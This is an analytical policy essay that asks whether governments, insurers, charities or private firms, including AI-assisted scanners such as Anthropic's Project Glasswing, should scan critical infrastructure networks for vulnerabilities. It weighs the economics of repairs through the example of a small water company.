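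Deletion does not help if the thief takes over the scanner. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid their own code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. A state-run AI agent inside thousands of networks would be an even better target. For an occasional test, the water company can give the agent an account that expires the next morning. A blue agent needs continuous access because it has to watch the network all the time, which is a strong reason to keep its powers narrow.

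### Checks that do not rely on the agency's word

Taking the NCSC out of GCHQ would be the most obvious remedy for the intelligence conflict, but Levy opposed it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that the rest of the intelligence community would keep looking for flaws, and that a separate NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. His argument is persuasive for flaws that spies discover, but it doesn't apply to flaws that a scanner finds on an owner's behalf. The law could require the NCSC to report those to the maker without any equities process. GCHQ would lose nothing it has now, and owners would not have to wonder whether they had let in a spy. CISA's recent history is another reason not to rely on separation, since a civilian agency faces pressures of its own.

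Publishing the probes lets owners verify what reaches their systems. For a new flaw, the agency might have to wait a few days before publishing the probe, so that attackers can't use it to find vulnerable systems. An AI agent has no fixed probes to publish, so each owner would need the full log of what the agent did on their network.

Only an independent auditor can check what happens to the results after a scan. Britain's commissioner is a good model, though his office is stretched. It has taken on the equities process and other duties without extra money, and its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%. Among other problems, it found that MI5 and GCHQ could not locate a considerable number of storage devices and computers that might have held material classified up to top secret, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. When a foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner documents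 in July 2024, he used his legal powers and got them from the minister's successor two months later. Parliament's intelligence committee has complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own resources and remit (ISC 2025).

An auditor that relies on the agency to report problems can also learn of them too late. In a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the government accepted that MI5 had known since May 2016 of a very high risk that it was breaking its legal duties on the data it held. MI5 should have told the commissioner but did not. The scanner's auditor should therefore automatically receive a copy of every search of the results, and publish how many searches came from outside the scanning team.

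The simplest way to limit misuse is for the agency not to hold the full results. An internal scan could run on the water company's own equipment, leave its report there, and send the agency only a list of the known flaws that remain. A regulator could still ask the company for the report, and the technician's laptop may be easier to break into than a government server. But a thief would get one company's weaknesses instead of a whole country's, and a minister or an intelligence officer would have to ask each company for its report. The agency would see less of new attacks that spread from one network to the next, so the company should be able to send more when it chooses.

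## Could private providers do the job instead, and does AI change the answer?

A state that leaves the scanning to others holds no national list of weaknesses for anyone to steal. The NCSC already accepts that it should step back where it can. *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (Whitehouse and Ellison, August 2024) set out two principles for the agency's next generation of automated services. The NCSC would offer a service only where the market could not, for instance because the work needed the agency's legal authority or its place in government. It would also aim to hand most successful new services to a private firm or another part of government within three years.

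A market can fail because nobody sells a service, but also because the owners who need it most never buy it. Britain could have dozens of excellent scanning products and still have a small water company whose old gateway none of them has scanned.

### A market with reluctant customers

The NCSC first applied its test to external attack surface management (EASM), the industry's term for products that scan networks from outside. Twenty suppliers answered its call for free or cheap trials, and it picked ten products, mainly for their technical variety. Twenty-seven volunteer organisations ran 35 trials, most lasting about a month. The NCSC concluded that the market was thriving, with good products at many prices and some free versions.

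The products were especially good at finding systems their customers had lost track of. One charity had registered a single domain and one subdomain with the NCSC, but a product found nearly 250 active subdomains. A large company learned of more than 70 internet addresses beyond those it had listed. Other organisations discovered old websites they thought they had switched off. Early Warning and America's Cyber Hygiene cover only what the owner registers, so the commercial products are better than these opt-in state services at finding forgotten systems.

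The products were less good at helping customers decide what to fix. They gave similar problems very different severity ratings. The NCSC saw a motive for high ratings, because customers tend to act only on serious problems and suppliers want their products to look useful. In about half of the interviews, suppliers wanted an independent authority to settle which problems matter, and they strongly urged the NCSC to do this. One participant said that mentioning the NCSC had helped to convince decision makers, and the NCSC concluded that its backing had led to changes that would not otherwise have happened. The state can back private scans in this way without doing the scanning itself.

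Demand was weaker than supply. Some volunteers hesitated even over free scans, and many did not know what EASM stood for. After the trials, 71% said they would choose to use such a product in future, and cost was a major concern for those who were unsure. These organisations volunteered for a security experiment, so the share among ordinary small firms is presumably lower.

The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts the British industry's annual revenue at £14.7 billion across 2,603 firms. The £60 million for Cyber Shield's first phase is about 0.4% of that. The state could not replace the industry, so the practical question is which owners to help among those the industry does not reach.

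### When the state withdrew

On 31 March 2026 the NCSC retired Mail Check and Web Check, which it had run since 2017. Web Check looked for problems such as invalid certificates and unpatched content management systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools*, the agency retired them because commercial products could do the work and it wanted the resources for new projects. It offered users a buyer's guide.

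Report URI's *When Free National Security Tooling Goes Away* argues that a useful public safety net has gone and that some organisations will notice only later. Report URI sells a replacement for much of Mail Check, so it benefits from raising the alarm. But it admits that it can replace only a small part of Web Check, which makes its warning about gaps more credible. UKAuthority's *NCSC makes cyber security tools available for schools* reports that the checks had produced more than 2,700 urgent findings in a scan of 10,800 college and university domains, or about one for every four domains.

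The NCSC restricted Web Check to public bodies, schools and universities, registered charities and social housing providers, so a privately owned water company could not have used it. Councils still have free help. The government's Local Digital site lists a Vulnerability Monitoring Service for the public sector and a separate online tool that checks an organisation's public systems without any installation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that members of Early Warning would keep receiving findings from the retired tools. The worst-placed organisations are probably small charities that never joined Early Warning and have nobody to read a buyer's guide.

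Certificates and email settings are public, so the NCSC could measure the loss by checking its former members' domains now and comparing the results with those from before the closure. If many domains do worse now, private providers have not replaced the service.

### Insurers

Insurers have more reason than most organizations that scan networks to care whether an owner fixes a weakness, because they pay if an intruder uses it. Many scan a customer's internet-facing systems before offering cover, and some scan again when a new flaw appears. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's research body, reports that in March 2024 insurers warned policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and explained how to patch it.

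Some evidence suggests that their scans pick out real risks. Meeting papers from the NAIC (2024), the association of American state insurance regulators, cite a finding by the insurer Coalition that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. The flaw did not necessarily cause the extra claims. InsurTech Analyst's *KYND study exposes cyber risk delays for insurers* reports a scanning firm's view that a weakness left open for months is a sign that an organisation struggles with repairs in general.

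An outside scan still misses a great deal. Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls* reports that half of the ransomware incidents among Coalition's policyholders began at a VPN or firewall, the kind of device the water company uses for remote access. But in 40–60% of those cases the intruder logged in with a stolen password, which a version check could not have revealed. Gallagher's *Can Scanning Technologies Predict Claims?*, a 2023 study by the insurance broker, also shows that five scanners scored the same companies differently.

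Insurance would push owners to make repairs if safer networks cost less to insure, but so far the link between security and price looks weak. In a study summarised by the Geneva Association, Dingchen Ning of the University of St Gallen examined American policies sold through one large broker between 2019 and 2022, and found that small firms' security scores made no meaningful difference to their premiums. Insurers relied mostly on questionnaires that the firms filled in themselves, and limited their risk by capping cover. In a separate survey, nearly a third of policyholders did not know that their policy included free security services.

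AI may make insurers more demanding. S&P Global quotes Tom Draper, who manages a specialist underwriter's British business, as saying that insurers need to match attackers' scanning when they choose customers. That could mean refusing the weakest ones. Allianz has already turned down an airport, partly because staff could log in remotely without a second check. An insurer that rejects the water company protects itself, but the company's customers still depend on the same gateway.

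### Charities and donated help

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation, scans the whole internet and reports what it finds to network owners and national agencies free of charge. *Sources of Information*, from Ireland's NCSC, explains that the agency passes on such reports by emailing whoever is responsible for the affected address and asking internet providers to forward the message to their customers. Shadowserver thus does the scanning, while the state contributes its authority and contacts. Shadowserver's weakness is its funding, and in 2020 it had to look for new money at short notice when Cisco, its main sponsor, withdrew.

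American water utilities have two newer sources of free help. The National Rural Water Association and a group of volunteer hackers launched the Water Watch Center in August, which pays security firms to watch rural utilities' networks for intruders and advise their staff (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). In Project Watershed 250, the government brings the parties together and private firms do the work. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 companies giving Texan utilities free services in the six-month pilot, with CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency as partners.

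These schemes, like Scan for Good, reach owners who would never have bought a scan, and they offer people as well as software. But the water company will still have no security team when a six-month pilot ends, and a supplier that works for free probably hopes to win customers later. A state that relied on donated services would need a plan for what to do if the donors lost interest.

### Project Glasswing and after

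AI companies run their own programmes for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase among the firms that in April got access to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

In the project's May update, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, the free code that most products depend on. Only 75 had been patched. The maintainers had had little time to fix the rest, but some had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Meanwhile, companies using a public version of the tools on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that companies can fix their own code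 at once, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers.

The gap then widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, reports that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings by 2 November but had published only 7,349 of them on its register, which marks 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, the total had grown by 11,813, the register by 4,613 and the number of fixes by only 15. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the curl program, had analysed 34 reports, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

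The figure of 217 probably understates the repairs, since Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work. Most findings had also not yet reached a maintainer. A fairer measure comes from September, before Anthropic published thousands more findings. Maintainers had then fixed 202 of the 2,736 on the register, or about 7%, which is still slow. The delay may have done little harm so far, because attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. Anthropic (2026) concedes that the project has not yet reduced risk enough.

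Since October, Anthropic has offered help closer to what the water company needs. Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that critical infrastructure operators of any size can apply for its broadest tier of access. That tier suits analysis more than attack. In a test of multi-stage hacking, Anthropic's safeguards stopped 46 of 50 attempts in that tier and none in the tier meant for professional testers. The technician could therefore use the model to study a suspicious file, but would need an approved firm to test the network with it.

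Anthropic is also providing models and engineers to eleven security firms, consultancies and equipment makers that already serve power and water operators. It admits in its announcement that such systems are hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). For example, operators often cannot stop a plant to patch it, so a known flaw may stay open for years (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing.

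### When a free scan changes nothing

Suppose a flaw in the water company's gateway gives intruders a 5% chance of getting in. A break-in would cost the company £2 million, and would cost its customers, local businesses and the nearest hospital a total of £20 million. The expected loss is £100,000 for the company and £1 million for everyone else. Replacing the gateway and rearranging the engineers' remote access would cost £150,000.

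The repair is a bargain for the public because it costs £150,000 and prevents £1.1 million in expected losses. But only £100,000 of those losses would fall on the company, so if it counts only its own money, it leaves the hole. Economists call the other £1 million an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. A free scan tells the company about the hole but doesn't change the cost of the repair or the company's own expected loss.

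| What changes | Company's cost of leaving the hole | Company's cost of repair | Does it repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free scan | £100,000 | £150,000 | No |
| Insurance that pays 80% of its losses, at a premium that ignores the hole | £20,000 | £150,000 | No |
| £60,000 voucher towards the repair | £100,000 | £90,000 | Yes |
| Liability for a tenth of other people's losses | £200,000 | £150,000 | Yes |
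| AI halves the cost of repair | £100,000 | £75,000 | Yes |
| AI doubles the chance of a break-in | £200,000 | £150,000 | Yes |

Real directors do not calculate so coldly, and a scan could change their decision if the warning could later help a regulator to fine the company. The example still shows why insurers cannot close the gap alone. The Geneva Association's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026) argues that insurers have an interest in reducing harm to third parties as well as to policyholders. That is true only of harm the policyholder is legally liable for. Since customers of a hacked British company find it hard to sue, the insurer would never have to pay most of the £1 million.

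Free scans make more sense when the repair is cheap. Suppose one company in a hundred has never changed the password its contractor set, and that dealing with this properly would cost £2,000. A company that does not know whether it is affected would gain £980 on average from a scan (1% of £98,000), so it would not pay £1,500 for one. The public as a whole would gain £10,980 (1% of £1,098,000), so it is worth the state paying for the scan. If AI cut the price to £200, the company would have reason to buy its own.

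### Paying owners or obliging them

A voucher lets the owner choose its supplier and keeps the state out of the network. In 2015 the British government offered small firms up to £5,000 each for specialist security advice from a £1 million fund, enough for 200 full vouchers. A £60,000 voucher for the gateway would cost far more, but still much less than the £950,000 the public would gain from the repair. Some of the money would go to firms that would have made the repair anyway, and other firms might delay repairs in the hope of a grant.

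The state can also pay for people to help owners directly. MHCLG's *Supporting local government to reduce cyber risk through targeted interventions* (2025), from the ministry responsible for English councils, reports that more than 200 councils have completed a programme preparing them to assess their own security. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary by Franklin Kramer and two co-authors, calls for hands-on help for small utilities, with federal support. Hands-on help suits an owner with one technician better than a voucher, which leaves the owner to choose a supplier and manage the work.

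Legal duties cost the state less, but they tend to miss small owners. Britain's security rules for essential services cover drinking-water suppliers that serve 200,000 people or more, which excludes the small water company. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the rules to medium and large firms that manage other organisations' computers, but the contractor may be too small to be covered. For small firms, the government mostly relies on persuasion, such as the Cyber Essentials campaign that DSIT (2026) announced in March.

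Legal duties on manufacturers help small owners without requiring them to do anything. Since 2024 British law has banned factory passwords that are the same on every device, or easy to guess, in consumer products such as cameras and home routers. Extending the ban to business equipment, and to the contractors who install it, would prevent the water company's password problem. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which is due to apply in full from December 2027, will require manufacturers to provide security updates for as long as they can expect a product to stay in use, normally at least five years. That would help with the company's next gateway, but not with one it bought years ago.

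### Does AI strengthen the case for the state?

One argument for state scanning is scale. Wing, in *External Attack Surface Management*, argues that scanning one organisation is a solved problem but scanning a nation is not, because no commercial customer operates at that size. He overstates the technical difficulty, since Shadowserver and commercial databases already scan the whole internet. But he is right that the hard work comes afterwards. In large companies' scanning programmes, 40–60% of the effort goes into finding out who owns what the scan found. A national programme must do this for strangers' machines. To identify an owner, CISA can subpoena an internet provider, a power no private scanner has.

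The state can also compare results across organisations. If fifty water companies use the same contractor and the same initial password, each company's security supplier sees one weak login. Only somebody with results from all fifty can see that a single intruder could reach them all in a night, and an AI agent could look for such patterns much faster than analysts. When a new flaw appears, the state can search for it faster because one decision can start a search of the whole country, whereas insurers and suppliers check only their own customers.

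Access to restricted models seemed to be another advantage in April, but it lasted about six months, less time than most governments need to build a service. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, and by October a municipal utility could apply for a newer model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a further route, through security products that defenders already use.

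Critics of a state scanner argue that if an AI test costs a few hundred pounds, owners can buy their own from a supplier that answers to them rather than to a ministry. AI also lets vendors patch flaws for every customer at once, as Mozilla did with Firefox, which leaves less to scan for. But such patches do little to protect the water company's gateway, and they don't address the contractor's password at all.

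Their best argument is that if too few skilled people are available to make repairs, a national scanner will lengthen the queue, as Glasswing did for open-source maintainers. At £45 an hour, Cyber Shield's first £60 million would pay about 800 technicians for a year. Helping owners who already know about a weakness but cannot fix it, those technicians might prevent more break-ins than a better list of weaknesses would. Nobody has compared the two, but a trial could do so by giving some vulnerable organisations an AI scan and others a technician for the same money.

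Critics are also right to warn that a single state scanner would be a single point of failure, but using private providers does not avoid that risk. SolarWinds and CrowdStrike are both private-sector companies. A SolarWinds update spread the Russian officers' code, and a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed some 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Several private scanners built on one AI model would also share that model's blind spots and depend on its supplier's decisions.

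### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether owners will buy scans once they are cheap enough, as people who favour private provision assume. The evidence so far suggests that many won't. Free scanning products already exist, the NCSC struggled to give trials away, many policyholders don't know about services they have paid for, and Early Warning reaches fewer than one British business in a hundred. Inattention seems to hold these owners back more than price does, and cheaper AI does not solve that. Even so, the state may not have to do the scanning. The water company's contractor already has access and a commercial reason to check, and a duty on contractors to scan the equipment they manage would cover many small owners who never think about scanning.

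People who favour state scanning tend to assume that owners lack information. That is true of a forgotten server or an unchanged password, which owners can fix quickly once they know about it. But when a gateway needs replacing, owners lack money, and a warning doesn't help with that. The notification trials are consistent with both points, since warnings worked best where the change was small and the law required it. AI would weaken the critics' case most if it made repairs cheap, but it has made far less visible progress on repairs than on finding flaws.

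They also differ over whether the state needs its own scanner to get a nationwide view. The NCSC tried relying on bought data for the public internet and gave that up in 2022, but it has no such experience with private networks. It could begin by paying suppliers to report how many of their customers still have a particular flaw, without naming the customers, and then see what it can't learn from those counts.
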